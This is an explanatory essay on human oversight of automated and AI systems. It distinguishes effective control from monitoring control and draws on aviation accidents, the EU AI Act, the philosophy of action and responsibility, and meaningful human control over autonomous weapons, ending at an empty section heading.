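# Effective Control and Monitoring in Human Oversight of AI Systems

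## Causing an outcome and keeping watch over it

Human oversight is the supervision of automated systems by people, usually to catch errors and prevent harm. Pilots and power-station operators have practised it for decades. Article 14 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, now requires effective human oversight of high-risk AI systems too. This leaves open what the supervising person must be able to do. They may need the power to change the system's behaviour, or they may need to monitor it so that they notice when something goes wrong. People who have one of these abilities usually have the other, so it is easy to overlook that the two are distinct.

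In an automated furnace at a steel plant, a controller compares the chamber temperature with a set point and adjusts the gas supply to close the difference. A shift engineer on the plant floor can change the set point or cut off the gas. But if her gauge has failed and the only working readout is in a laboratory across the yard, she could melt the load or let it go cold without knowing it. A technician in the laboratory could follow the temperature to the degree but couldn't change it.

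The engineer has effective control, which is the power to bring about, change or stop an outcome, whether or not she uses it. The technician has monitoring control, which means he tracks the parameters relevant to the outcome so that he knows when someone should respond. There are four possible positions, since a person can have both kinds of control, either one alone, or neither.

| Position | Example |
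|---|---|
| Both | An engineer at the control panel with a working gauge |
| Effective control only | The same engineer after the gauge fails |
| Monitoring control only | The technician reading the temperature in the laboratory |
| Neither | The customer waiting for the steel |

Monitoring control requires knowing when a reading calls for a response, as well as seeing it. A technician who reads 1,240 degrees but doesn't know what temperature the steel can stand can't tell when to respond. He also has to watch the right thing. In *Who's Afraid of Robots?*, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio (2014) imagine a security guard who attentively watches the entrance to a bank all night and learns in the morning that robbers came in from underneath.

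Effective control also requires that an intervention take effect in time. If overheating spoils a load in ten seconds and the gas valve takes a minute to close, the engineer cannot save that load by closing the valve and can only protect the next one.

One could reasonably object that monitoring alone is not control. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) defines control as the ability to set plausibly attainable goals and reliably achieve them, which requires, among other things, a working loop of sensing, decision-making and intervention. By that standard neither the engineer nor the technician controls the furnace, because each has only part of the loop. The plant as a whole may control it, if the technician can reach the engineer when needed. The paper also treats control as relative to who holds it and at what level, so an organisation can control a furnace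 that no individual in it controls. The objection seems right as far as it goes, and it is a reason to treat "monitoring control" as one part of control. "Effective control" and "monitoring control" are only working labels, and the philosophers who come closest to this distinction use other terms.

### Power, results and reasons

Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio distinguish control, which they regard as a capacity, from the activity of controlling. Their example is automatic lighting in a university corridor. The department's staff no longer flip a switch, but they still control the lights as long as they chose the system in a meeting and could reverse that choice in another. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio describe the staff as having outsourced the monitoring of the lights, and suggest that this can leave people with more control than before, because the sensor makes up for laziness and forgetfulness.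 Di Nucci returned to the theme in his book *The Control Paradox* (2020), whose title refers to how technologies that people adopt to gain control also make them fear losing it.

A person can therefore have effective control without using it. An engineer who leaves the set point alone all night has had effective control all night. (Guidance control, a term from the philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, means acting from one's own mechanism when that mechanism responds to reasons.) How much power a person must hold in reserve depends on the case. For corridor lights, Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio think access to the next department meeting may be enough. But a political leader who approved the use of autonomous drones does not control them without a shut-down button, though the leader may bear responsibility for them. Di Nucci and Santoni de Sio offer no general rule, but presumably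 it matters how much harm can happen before the person is able to intervene.

A person who has both kinds of control may not use either well. *Flight-Deck Automation* (Wiener and Curry, 1980), a NASA study of cockpit automation, describes a landing approach in which the autopilot followed a bend in the radio glide path and pitched the aircraft sharply down at 500 feet above the ground. The pilot was fully aware of what was happening and had the controls in front of him, but he did not react until the aircraft was very low and he had to pull up.

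This is why effective oversight needs a definition separate from that of effective control. Oversight is effective when it reduces risk. *Keeping an Eye on AI* (Gaube, Langer and colleagues, 2026) ties effectiveness to fewer and less severe harms, and counts the risks that human intervention itself creates. Those risks can be serious. Wiener and Curry describe a Texas International DC-9 that was accelerating for take-off at Denver when the control column began to shake, warning of an imminent stall. Airspeed and pitch were normal and the alarm was false. With a split second to choose, the crew abandoned the take-off and ran off the end of the runway, wrecking much of the aircraft and injuring some of the passengers. They had the power to act and were watching their instruments, but their intervention caused the damage. Wiener and Curry concede that the crew are hard to blame, because continuing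 in an aircraft that might not fly could have been much worse.

A last confusion comes from the word "tracking". The technician tracks the furnace by following its temperature. In the literature on meaningful human control, the tracking condition instead requires the system's behaviour to vary with the relevant human reasons. Meaningful human control is the kind of control people need to remain properly responsible for what an automated system does. A furnace that cuts its gas whenever someone opens the chamber door partly meets the tracking condition even with nobody watching, since people have good reason to want the gas off at that moment. The companion tracing condition, which is also not about monitoring, requires that an outcome lead back to at least one person who understood the system and their responsibility for it.

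### Who stands where

What someone can change and see in an AI system depends a good deal on their role in its life cycle. An operator uses or supervises the system while it runs, and a developer designs, trains or builds it. The EU AI Act instead classifies parties by legal responsibility. A provider develops an AI system or has one developed, and places it on the market or puts it into service. A deployer uses the system under its own authority.

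The split between the engineer and the technician can also occur between organisations. Suppose a company trains a model that ranks emergency patients by urgency and sells it to a hospital. The company is both developer and provider. If it had commissioned the model from a contractor and sold it under its own name, the contractor would be the developer and the company would still be the provider. The hospital is the deployer, and the nurse who reads the rankings is an operator. The nurse can disregard a ranking but cannot retrain the model. The company can retrain it, but because it never sees the patients, it may not learn that the rankings are going wrong unless the hospital reports back.

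In *Constitutive vs. Corrective*, Baum and Laux (2026) place the deployer's cycle of setting up a system, running it and inspecting the results within a longer period, from first deployment to decommissioning. The provider remains responsible for design and updates throughout that period, so the company may still be able to change a feature that the hospital has to accept as given.

### In the loop and on the loop

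Discussions of oversight usually describe the supervising person by position, as a "human in the loop" or a "human on the loop". *Humanwashing* (Wilson, Swana and colleagues, 2026) argues that this metaphor does harm. Someone kept in the loop by a colleague receives information, normally without being expected to act on it. In a control loop, readings travel from sensors to a controller and instructions travel back to the machinery. The phrase "human in the loop" reassures people by suggesting a control loop, when often the person only receives information. Wilson and colleagues point out that most deployed decision systems have no return path for instructions at all. They use "humanwashing", by analogy with "greenwashing", for language that makes a product look safer than anyone has shown it to be.

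Baum and Laux also object to the spatial metaphors, but they keep the two names and define them in causal terms. A human is in the loop if the process cannot produce a decision without their contribution. A human is on the loop if the process does not need them, but they can prevent, change or override its output. The distinction depends on what happens by default, when nobody outside the process steps in. They compare the person in the loop to a gate and the person on the loop to a switch.

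The line between causing an outcome and keeping watch over it runs between two neighbouring steps on a scale of automation that Raja Parasuraman, Thomas Sheridan and Christopher Wickens published in 2000. At level five, the computer carries out its suggestion if the human approves. At level six, it gives the human a limited time to veto and then goes ahead. On the scale, this is one more increment of machine authority, but Baum and Laux see it as a change of kind. If a hospital's prescribing software needs a doctor's approval, no prescription goes out while the doctor is asleep. If the doctor instead has ten minutes to object and sleeps through them, every prescription goes out, including the wrong ones. Approval is not always the safer design, because an emergency brake that waited for permission would be useless.

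One person can be both in the loop and on the loop for the same machine. In Baum and Laux's example, a car asks its driver to confirm each lane change, so the driver is in the loop for lane changes. The car picks its own route around traffic unless the driver overrides it, so the driver is on the loop for routing. Emergency braking happens too fast for the driver to correct, but a driver who can adjust its sensitivity beforehand still has some influence. This influence is a form of anticipatory oversight, which means setting and revising the conditions under which a system acts. Someone who reviews a system's logs once a week is also on the loop, but can correct only later decisions because the logged ones have already taken effect.

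A person may watch attentively and decide not to step in. If the output cannot take effect without their sign-off, they are in the loop, even if signing off is routine. If it can take effect without sign-off, their decision not to intervene makes no causal difference to that output. Baum and Laux still think the watching served a purpose, because the person would have vetoed a defective output.

Both definitions require some effective control, since a person in the loop can stop a decision by withholding their part and a person on the loop can prevent or change one. Neither requires the person to know what they are approving or letting through. The furnace technician knows everything but cannot alter anything, so he or she is neither in the loop nor on it.

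Baum and Laux bring in monitoring only when they define the human overseer, a person who is systematically prepared, and in a position, to monitor operations consciously and intervene if necessary, so as to reduce the risks from AI substantially. They admit that nobody has settled how much reduction is substantial. A clerk who clicks "approve" on every case without looking is in the loop but is not an overseer. *On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight* (Sterz, Baum and colleagues, 2024) too made the power to effect a relevant change a condition of effective oversight, but it classed monitoring a system's performance as an additional duty that an overseer might have, outside oversight proper. The difference may be partly one of wording, since Kevin Baum is an author of both papers, but it still matters to anyone writing a job description or a law.

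Even genuine monitoring can lack independence. Baum and Laux describe a clinician who supervises an early-warning system in an intensive care unit and can override its priorities. After long use, her own sense of which patients are in danger has come to resemble the system's predictions, so she may miss the same patients it misses.

### Supervisors and pilots

The idea that a supervisor's work has separable parts predates current AI. In 1978 Thomas Sheridan, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, and his colleagues published a study of undersea teleoperators, machines that people operate remotely. Wilson and colleagues reproduce part of one of the study's diagrams as an example of a real human in the loop. In it, a machine's sensors, controller and actuators form a circuit that can run without a person, and a longer circuit connects the machine to a person who can monitor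 it, operate it directly or reprogram it. Sheridan called this arrangement supervisory control.

His later handbook chapter, *Human Supervisory Control of Automation* (2021), divides the supervisor's work into five successive steps: planning, teaching, monitoring, intervening and learning. At the furnace, the engineer would work out a heating schedule, program the controller with it, watch the temperature, step in if it strayed, and revise the schedule for the next load based on the results. The supervisor affects the machine through teaching and intervening, not through monitoring. The supervisor also sees less than someone working by hand, because the automation returns summarised feedback that can omit important readings.

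Writing about aviation in 1980, Earl Wiener of the University of Miami and Renwick Curry of NASA's Ames Research Center stated plainly that "automation of control and automation of monitoring are quite independent of one another." *Humanwashing*, by Wilson and colleagues, quotes this sentence and cites the version published in the journal *Ergonomics* that October. However, the page number it gives, 13, belongs to the NASA memorandum of that June, where the sentence appears directly above a chart with control on one axis and monitoring on the other.

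Wiener and Curry pointed out that automation includes cockpit alarms as well as the autopilots people took the word to mean, since an alarm takes over a task of watching. An automatic landing automates control, so the pilot monitors the computer with hands off the controls. The ground proximity warning system, which alerts a crew flying too close to terrain, automates monitoring, so the computer monitors the pilot. Wiener and Curry credited this system with a dramatic fall in collisions with the ground after the United States made it mandatory in 1974. But a warning system leaves the response to the crew. In one landing Wiener and Curry describe, the alarm went off three times, but the captain carried on and crossed the runway threshold 61 knots too fast, and the aircraft overran the far end.

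Wiener and Curry's claim that the two tasks are independent is about design, meaning that an engineer can automate either one and leave the other to the crew. How well a person does one task may still depend on whether they are also doing the other. Wiener and Curry asked whether someone who only monitors detects failures better or worse than someone who is also steering, and whether automation lulls operators into low alertness, but they left both questions open.

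The worst accident in their paper involves nearly every combination of control and monitoring. On a clear night in December 1972, a landing-gear light failed to come on as an Eastern Airlines L-1011 neared Miami. The crew put the aircraft on autopilot at 2,000 feet and worked on the bulb, which they had trouble fitting back into its socket. They had the controls they needed to stop a descent, but they did not notice that the autopilot had disengaged and that the aircraft was slowly spiraling down. An altitude alert chimed loudly enough for the cockpit voice recorder to pick it up. A radar operator on the ground, who had no control over the aircraft, saw on his display that it was losing height and radioed the crew an ambiguous question. The aircraft crashed in the Everglades.

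## The coasting driver and control without acting

An engineer who leaves a set point alone all night has stopped acting on the machine, and so has a crew that hands its aircraft to the autopilot. It is less clear whether they have stopped controlling it. Philosophers of action have studied the same problem in a simpler case, a driver whose car is coasting.

In *The Problem of Action* (1978), Harry Frankfurt described a driver whose car coasts downhill under gravity alone. The driver is happy with its speed and direction and never touches the controls. Frankfurt held that the car still moves under the driver's guidance, because the driver "was prepared to intervene if necessary" and was in a position to do so more or less effectively. In *Frankfurt vs. Frankfurt*, Di Nucci takes this to mean that guidance requires the ability to intervene, not actual intervention, so a person can guide something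 passively.

Frankfurt was arguing against the causal theory of action, which had dominated the field since Donald Davidson's work of 1963. On that theory, a bodily movement is an action only if the person's own mental states, such as a desire and a belief, cause it and make sense of it. Davidson himself described a case that is a problem for the theory. A climber wants to be rid of the weight of the man on his rope, and the thought unnerves him so much that he loses his grip. His desire caused the movement and would have made sense of it, yet he did not let go on purpose. Frankfurt concluded that whether a movement is an action depends on whether the person is guiding it while it happens, not on its causal history.

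Frankfurt treats guidance as a special case of purposive behaviour, which is behaviour that can be adjusted to compensate for interfering forces. The widening of a pupil in the dark is purposive in this sense, but the person does not guide it. Behaviour is an action when the person makes the adjustments, or would make them if they were needed. Drivers on a clear road are still in control of their cars, even though nothing interferes. Frankfurt meant the car as an analogy for the body, where the mechanisms that can correct an arm's movement may never need to, but the analogy applies at least as well to the supervision of machines.

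Other philosophers have since used Frankfurt's view to build theories of passive, automatic and habitual action. *The Guidance Theory of Action* (2021) argues that the existing versions are problematic and that Elizabeth Anscombe's approach is preferable. For oversight, whether the driver has the car under control matters more than whether coasting is an action.

### The intervener who never intervenes

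Nine years before he described the coasting driver, Frankfurt invented another person who watches, could step in and never does. *Alternate Possibilities and Moral Responsibility* (1969) argues against the principle that people are morally responsible only for things they could have avoided doing. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility and the Principle of Alternative Possibilities* (2020), both sides in the debate over determinism usually took this principle for granted until about then.

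In Frankfurt's example, a man called Black wants Jones to do a certain thing but would rather not reveal this. He waits until Jones is about to decide. If Jones is going to decide against what Black wants, Black will change the decision with a threat, a potion, hypnosis or direct manipulation of Jones's brain. Jones then decides, for his own reasons, to do exactly what Black wants, and Black does nothing. Jones had no alternative, but Frankfurt thought him fully responsible because Black's readiness to intervene played no part in leading him to act. Frankfurt stipulates that Black is an excellent judge of what Jones is about to do. Few real supervisors have a signal as reliable as the one Frankfurt suggests in a footnote, where Jones's face always twitches before he decides one way and never before he decides the other.

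Black and the driver both watch, can step in, and get what they want without doing so. Yet it is much more natural to say that the driver controlled the car than that Black controlled what Jones did. The difference cannot be that, in Frankfurt's words, "everything happened just as it would have happened without Black's presence", because the car would also have rolled down the same stretch of road without the driver.

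The driver's control over the car does not come from having set it going, even though he presumably released the brake, whereas Black did nothing to start Jones deliberating. Suppose the driver faints halfway down and his passenger reaches for the wheel. She finds the car going exactly where she would like, so she keeps her hands ready without turning the wheel. She guides the car from then on, though she did not start it. A man who releases the handbrake and jumps out starts the car but does not guide it. He may well be responsible for where it ends up, but responsibility is a separate matter.

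Endorsement does not distinguish the driver either. The driver is satisfied with the car's course, but Black is just as satisfied with Jones's, and a pedestrian who watches the car go by may be as satisfied with its course as the driver is.

Ownership of the mechanism, meaning the process that actually produces the result, is more promising. Fischer (2010), in *Precis of My Way*, treats it as one of the two elements of guidance control. If somebody secretly stimulates a person's brain, the resulting choice may respond to reasons, but the reasoning is not the person's own. Gravity belongs to nobody, so no other agent has a better claim than the driver to be guiding the car while it rolls. Jones's deed comes from Jones's own deliberation, which explains why the deed is Jones's and not Black's. But Black may still control whether the deed happens, since Frankfurt himself says that "Black will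 have his way" whatever Jones is inclined to do.

Fischer (1999), in *Responsibility and Self-Expression*, quotes the philosopher Keith Wyma's account of first riding a bicycle without training wheels, at age four. Wyma's father ran alongside with his arms around him, holding him lightly and ready to tighten his grip if the boy faltered. The boy rode straight down the street, and his father never had to steady him. Wyma wondered whether the triumph was his own, and later concluded that it was, because he'd had the leeway to falter and hadn't. Fischer rejects the general principle that responsibility depends on such leeway. He argues that a person who escapes responsibility only because somebody else takes over escapes it by accident, and that the possibility of such an accident is too weak a basis for holding people responsible when nobody takes over.

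Whichever of them is right, the boy rode the bicycle and the father was in a position to stop him falling, so both could affect how the ride ended. The reluctance to say that Black controlled anything seems to come from confusing doing something with being able to affect the outcome. Black did not do what Jones did, but he had both effective control and monitoring control over whether it happened.

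Di Nucci comes close to this in a footnote. He remarks that if guidance means being able to intervene, then Black takes part even when he does nothing, because he can still correct or inhibit Jones. Di Nucci's main argument is that Frankfurt's two examples conflict. Suppose Black takes over Jones's brain to make him kill Smith. Jones can then no longer prevent or adjust what his own body does, so on the guidance view he isn't acting, and Black is the one who kills Smith. Jones therefore kills Smith only if Black doesn't intervene, and the example no longer shows that Jones couldn't have avoided killing him.

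A defender of Frankfurt could reply that Black might interfere less, grabbing the wheel just long enough to make the right exit and then letting Jones drive on. Di Nucci answers that Jones, who was heading somewhere else, would turn back as soon as he could. Black would then have to keep correcting him, which amounts to taking over, or go back to watching him, which restores the original arrangement. A supervisor who overrides a consistently biased machine is in much the same position, because the override corrects one output without removing the bias.

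### In control of the car without control over it

John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza use cases like Black's to separate guidance control from regulative control. In *Responsibility, Control, and Omissions*, Fischer (1997) explains the distinction with the example of a driver who steers a car to the right and, as is normally the case, could have steered it left. The driver exercises guidance control by actually steering the car, and his power to steer it somewhere else is regulative control.

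Fischer then supposes that the car is a driving-school car with dual controls. The learner steers right in the normal way, but if she had shown any inclination to go elsewhere, the instructor would have made the car go right anyway. The learner has guidance control without regulative control. As Fischer puts it, she controls the car but does not have control *over* it. He and Ravizza hold that guidance control is the only kind of control that moral responsibility requires.

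The instructor gets little attention in this example, but she is in the supervisor's position. The learner steers, but the car goes only where the instructor allows. The word "guidance" can mislead here. The coasting driver guides the car in Frankfurt's sense, but he has more in common with the instructor than with the learner, because his hands are still and his claim to control rests on what he could do. Effective control is likewise close to regulative control. Frankfurt adds that the person must be prepared to intervene when necessary. This brings in monitoring, because the person needs some way of telling when intervention is necessary.

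Guidance control also requires a mechanism that responds to reasons. Fischer and Ravizza divide this responsiveness into receptivity, the ability to recognise reasons, and reactivity, the ability to act on them. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks (2024), in *Artificial agents*, describe the pair as receptivity to moral reasons in thought and reactivity to them in action. A furnace engineer is receptive if she reads the gauge and understands that the load is about to spoil, and she is also reactive if she then cuts the gas. In Wiener and Curry's study, the pilot who watched his autopilot pitch the aircraft down at 500 feet was aware of the problem well before he reacted to it.

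Both abilities come in degrees. Fischer calls a mechanism strongly reasons-responsive if a person using it would recognise any sufficient reason to do otherwise and act on it. This is too strict a condition for blame, because it would excuse everyone who knows better but gives in to temptation. Weak responsiveness requires only one possible situation in which the person would do otherwise for a good reason, which is too lax. *Reasons-Responsiveness and Moral Responsibility* illustrates what Fischer and Ravizza call the "problem of strange patterns" with a shoplifter who passes the weak test but does not intuitively seem responsible on that basis. An engineer who would cut the gas at 1,300 degrees but could see no reason to cut it at 1,400 would also pass the weak test.

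Fischer and Ravizza settle on moderate responsiveness, which requires a coherent pattern of recognising reasons but only one possible case of acting on a sufficient reason. Kozlovski (2025), in *Reasons underdetermination in meaningful human control*, explains that the tracking condition adapts this idea to systems that include AI. *Receptivity, reactivity and the successful psychopath* (2015) challenges this compromise, arguing that psychopathy shows that the ability to recognise reasons and the ability to act on them each divide into at least two sub-systems. If so, a person who reacts to one kind of reason may be unable to react to another.

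The standard is lopsided because Fischer and Ravizza want to know whom to hold responsible. People who can recognise a reason and act on it can be blamed for not acting on it. But the standard is a poor one for choosing a supervisor, because a nurse who recognises every bad triage ranking and overrides one in a thousand could satisfy it, and her patients would be hardly any safer. Effective oversight needs something closer to strong responsiveness, at least for the errors that matter most.

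Two other accounts put less weight on blame. Daniel Dennett, in *Elbow Room* (1984), treats control as the ability to steer a thing into whichever of its normal states one wants. Joshua Shepherd treats it as the ability to carry out a plan reliably across a range of circumstances. On either account, the coasting driver controls the car as long as the equipment works and he is paying attention. Black seems to have control too, since he would get his way whatever Jones preferred.

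Dennett's and Shepherd's accounts give different results for a skilled driver who often looks away from the road. He can put the car wherever he wants whenever he thinks to, which seems to satisfy Dennett's formula on its own. But his plan to reach the bottom without hitting anyone would fail in many of the situations he might meet on the road, so by Shepherd's standard he has less control. That makes Shepherd's account more useful for oversight. Someone still has to decide which circumstances count, since a driver who can cope with rain and stray dogs is a good driver even if he couldn't cope with an earthquake.

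### Watching and rightly doing nothing

Suppose a hospital pharmacist supervises a dispensing machine overnight. The machine releases each prescription after thirty seconds unless she blocks it, so she is on the loop. She checks all 200 prescriptions, finds them correct and blocks none. At another hospital with the same machine, the pharmacist goes home at midnight, and the same 200 prescriptions go out unchecked. The two machines' records are identical.

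The first pharmacist's watching made no causal difference to any of these outputs, but it changed what Baum and Laux call their "modal profile", meaning what would have happened if things had been different. If the machine had prepared ten times the right dose, the first pharmacist would have stopped it, while the second would have been at home and missed it. Baum and Laux add that the first pharmacist's watching certifies the output and is much of what effective oversight consists of. If she blocks a dose, she becomes causally necessary to what happens in that case, as a person in the loop is in every case.

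The first hospital is safer even on nights when the pharmacist doesn't intervene, just as a building with a fire escape is safer on days without a fire, although this may seem a small benefit for a night's wages. The hospital could test this claim by slipping a wrong dose into the queue, with someone ready to retrieve it, and seeing whether the pharmacist blocks it. Without a test like that, or a history of errors she has caught, a night with no interventions is weak evidence that she was watching.

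A machine could change the modal profile too. Frankfurt noted that a programmed machine or natural forces could take Black's place without affecting the example. A limiter that refuses any dose above a set maximum would have caught the tenfold error as surely as the pharmacist. But it would miss a normal dose of the wrong drug, unless someone had designed it to check for that. So one reason to have a human watcher is that she may recognise errors the designers did not foresee.

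The other part concerns responsibility. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks note that philosophers typically regard autonomous machines as minimal agents, which can reason, decide and act on their own but cannot respond to moral considerations. They call the ability to respond to moral considerations moral control. They define a control gap as a shortfall between the causal control that an artificial agent exercises and the moral control it ought to have or imitate, and list meaningful human control as one way to close it. On this view, the dispensing machine lies between the coasting car and Jones. Unlike gravity, it makes decisions, but nobody can fairly blame it for a wrong dose as they could blame Jones.

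The pharmacist can be responsible for what she lets through. Fischer extends guidance control to omissions, with two requirements. The failure to act must come from the person's own moderately reasons-responsive mechanism, and the event in the outside world must be suitably sensitive to that failure. Both requirements hold when the pharmacist lets a correct dose go, since she does so because she has judged it correct, and she could have held it back by pressing a button. She can take some credit for the dose, even though the machine would have released it without her.

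### Without brakes, and without attention

If the coasting driver's brakes and steering were disabled without his knowledge, he could remain just as alert and satisfied, and the car could still reach the bottom safely. On Frankfurt's account, he would not be guiding the car, because he could not intervene. He could not tell this from how he felt or from the car's path. He would have monitoring control without effective control, but would believe he had both.

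In one version of Fischer's example, the driver loses almost as much as the coasting driver but keeps guidance control. A hidden fault in the steering would make the car veer right if he tried to turn it any other way. He happens to steer right, the steering works normally, and Fischer says that he controls the car. This driver keeps some control without alternatives because his steering helps produce the turn. The coasting driver adds nothing to the car's motion, so he has no control once he can no longer change its course. Similarly, a supervisor on the loop who has not intervened controls the output only through what she could still do, so disconnecting her stop button removes all her control.

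Losing the brakes also affects responsibility. Fischer discusses a case from the philosopher Alison McIntyre, in which a forest ranger is too lazy to light a backfire that would stop an advancing forest fire. The ranger doesn't know that the truck's fuel has leaked out and the matches are wet. The ranger may be to blame for not trying, but not for failing to stop the fire. In McIntyre's second version, the fuel and matches are fine, but a neurologist is ready to block any serious thought of lighting the backfire. The ranger never seriously considers it, so the neurologist never intervenes. Here the ranger seems responsible for failing to stop the fire, because the backfire would have worked if the ranger had tried.

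The driver without brakes is like the ranger with wet matches. If a child runs out and the car hits her, the driver is not responsible for failing to stop, provided he had no way of knowing about the brakes. The second ranger is like a supervisor who approves a bad decision and later learns that his manager would have talked him out of objecting. By McIntyre's reasoning that is no excuse, since the manager never spoke to him and an objection would have worked. Fischer reaches these verdicts with a test that holds fixed the actual conditions, such as the wet matches, and sets aside interventions that never took place. He concedes that the test depends on what counts as a "triggering event", and that this term has unclear boundaries.

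If the driver has working brakes but is reading his phone, he still has effective control, because the car would stop if he pressed the pedal. But he no longer knows whether he needs to press it, and he isn't prepared to intervene in Frankfurt's sense unless something makes him look up. If a child steps out, whether he "could have stopped" depends on which facts one takes as given. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that what agents can do is relative to a set of facts, and philosophers have no consensus on which facts to include. The driver could have stopped given his skill and his brakes, but not given also that he was looking at the screen until the last second.

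The driver's inattention does not excuse him the way the missing brakes did. Fischer quotes Randolph Clarke's example of Sam, who promises to babysit but forgets. A scientist was ready to stop him from remembering, but never had to. Clarke holds Sam responsible for forgetting, and therefore for not turning up. Veluwenkamp and Hindriks make a similar point about people who do harm while drunk. Such people lack direct control at the time, but could have prevented the harm earlier, when sober. Likewise, the driver could have put his phone away at the top of the hill. If he hits the child, he will probably deserve the blame, but she will have been hit even though the brakes worked and there was someone to hold responsible.

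## Autonomous weapons and control by preset limits

An army officer wants to destroy a column of tanks. She programs a flying weapon with a grid square, a time window from one to three in the morning and a target type, then launches it. The weapon searches the square and attacks whatever its sensors identify as a tank. Nobody watches it or can call it back. Nathan Wood (2026) of Hamburg University of Technology calls such weapons "off the loop" because no human can guide or override them once they are in use.

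After the launch, the officer has neither effective control nor monitoring control. She is like the man who releases a car's handbrake and jumps out. But the man might first have made sure that the road was empty, that high walls ran along both sides and that the hill ended in a sandpit. He still wouldn't be guiding the car, but he would have determined most of what it could do before he released it. The officer hopes to limit the weapon in the same way by setting its grid square, time window and target type in advance.

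Weapons of this kind already exist. Amoroso and Tamburrini's *Toward a Normative Model of Meaningful Human Control over Weapons Systems* describes Israel's Harpy NG, which can fly over an assigned area for up to nine hours in search of enemy radar sources. Its operators don't have to do anything after activating it.

### Where "meaningful human control" came from

Wood credits the phrase "meaningful human control" to Richard Moyes of Article 36, a British non-governmental organisation. In 2013 Moyes called on the UK government to regulate autonomous weapons. He argued that efforts to prohibit them should centre on defining "meaningful human control over individual attacks", but Article 36 said little about what such control involved.

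This vagueness helped the phrase spread. Amoroso and Tamburrini note that governments could understand it without technical knowledge, and that it was ambiguous enough for delegations with different positions to share. The phrase also let delegates discuss how much human control a weapon needs without settling which weapons are autonomous. The US Department of Defense calls a weapon autonomous if, once activated, it can select and engage targets without further human intervention. That covers Israel's Iron Dome, which shoots down incoming rockets, and arguably even landmines. The UK Ministry of Defence reserved the word for systems that understand "higher level intent and direction", a standard that Amoroso and Tamburrini thought no existing weapon met.

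Five years after Moyes's appeal, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) argued in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems* that policy-makers and designers still lacked a detailed theory of meaningful human control, and set out to supply one. They began with two kinds of human involvement that are not enough. A person can be in the loop and only press a button by reflex whenever a light comes on. Another person may contribute a great deal to an attack without understanding what the weapon can do. Criminal law typically requires knowledge, intention and opportunity, so holding either of them responsible could be unfair, and a court might refuse to do it.

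### The tracking condition

In Fischer and Ravizza's account of guidance control, the mechanism behind an action is a process inside one person. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven widen the mechanism beyond the person. Some philosophers hold that thinking can extend beyond the brain into tools and surroundings. If so, the mechanism through which an officer acts can include a weapon, its interface, its operators and the procedures they follow. Applied to this whole arrangement, Fischer and Ravizza's requirement to respond to reasons becomes the tracking condition, and their requirement of ownership becomes the tracing condition.

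They take the idea of tracking from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge, which holds that a person who knows something would believe it if it were true and would not believe it if it were false. In their example, someone watching a Wimbledon final sees Federer reach match point against Nadal, switches off the television and concludes that Federer has won. But rain has stopped play, and the BBC is showing the previous year's final between the same two players. Federer goes on to win this year's final too. The viewer's belief is true and he has good grounds for it, but he doesn't know that Federer won, because he would have believed it even if Federer had lost.

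Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven apply this test to a weapon twice. The weapon must register the relevant facts, so that it would indicate children at the target if and only if children were there. Its behaviour must also follow the relevant human moral reasons, so that it would have behaved differently if those reasons had been different. A good record does not prove that a system passes. They describe an image classifier that sorted photographs of wolves and huskies without error by detecting the snow in the background of most of the wolf pictures, so it would have labelled a husky in the snow as a wolf.

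A system can track human reasons without responding to them perfectly. A probabilistic system qualifies if it responds reliably enough for its purpose, and people have to set that threshold case by case. The reasons can belong to someone other than the operator. A self-driving car that obeys traffic law against its driver's wishes tracks the reasons of legislators. The reasons can also be bad. If a commander uses a weapon for an unlawful attack, knowing that it cannot comply with the laws of war, the weapon tracks her reasons and she is plainly guilty.

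The officer's weapon may resemble an anti-tank weapon that Wood describes, which combines radar, acoustic and seismic sensors and can tell a tank from a car but not from a bulldozer. If one of the tanks had been a bulldozer, the weapon would still have attacked it. Taken alone, the weapon fails this test in the same way as the wolf classifier, because it detects heavy, loud vehicles rather than military ones.

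But the test applies to the whole arrangement, which includes the officer. If she had learned that people were working in the square with heavy machinery at night, she would have chosen a different square or hour. The arrangement therefore responds, through her, to the difference between tanks and bulldozers until launch. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven allow for this when they discuss cars. A vehicle that cannot deal safely with cyclists may still be under meaningful human control if engineers give it a lane that cyclists never enter.

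The arrangement cannot respond to changes after the launch that the weapon cannot detect. If a tank crew surrenders at half past one and the weapon cannot detect the surrender, it will attack them even though the reason for attacking has gone. Whether the officer's weapon satisfies the tracking condition therefore depends on how likely such changes are within the limits she set. A limit of two hours over an empty desert may satisfy the condition, but nine hours at the edge of a town would not.

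### The tracing condition

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven trace responsibility for what a system does back to the people who design, supply and use it, much as a drunk driver's responsibility can be traced to his decision to drink. In one of their examples, a pilot whose aircraft has an automatic collision-avoidance system should check beforehand that the system will let him do what he ought to do in an emergency. If he skips the check, he may be to blame for a crash. But he also has to rely on engineers, inspectors and mechanics, and if he did his part and they did not do theirs, they may be responsible.

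The tracing condition requires at least one person in this chain to meet two requirements. That person must understand, or be in a position to understand, what the system can do and what effects it may have. They must also understand that others may legitimately blame them for those effects. An army can have people who meet each requirement but nobody who meets both. For example, programmers may know a weapon's exact limits but assume that commanders are responsible for its use, while the commanders accept that responsibility but overestimate what the weapon can do.

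The officer satisfies the condition if she knows about the bulldozer problem and regards whatever the weapon hits as her doing. This is a lot to ask in practice. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven cite a list by Dan Saxon, a former war-crimes prosecutor, of what a general would have to consider before using such a weapon: its range, accuracy and explosive power, whether it can comply with the law in that particular place, whether the mission needs closer supervision, whether anyone could deactivate the weapon at once, whether the enemy could take it over, and how well its operators are trained. An official procedure requiring commanders to weigh all this does not make them able to do it. Commanders may also feel less responsible for decisions once they depend on computers to make them.

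Neither condition requires anyone to watch the weapon in flight. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that control in the morally relevant sense allows for distance in space and time. But they conclude that the robotic weapons of 2018 would not be under meaningful human control if they could start attacks unsupervised in an unstructured environment. Those weapons could not follow the reasoning that the law requires or adjust to the many morally relevant features of a battlefield. They accept that later weapons might be under meaningful human control, given better technology, better training and suitably restricted missions.

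### Proximal and distal reasons

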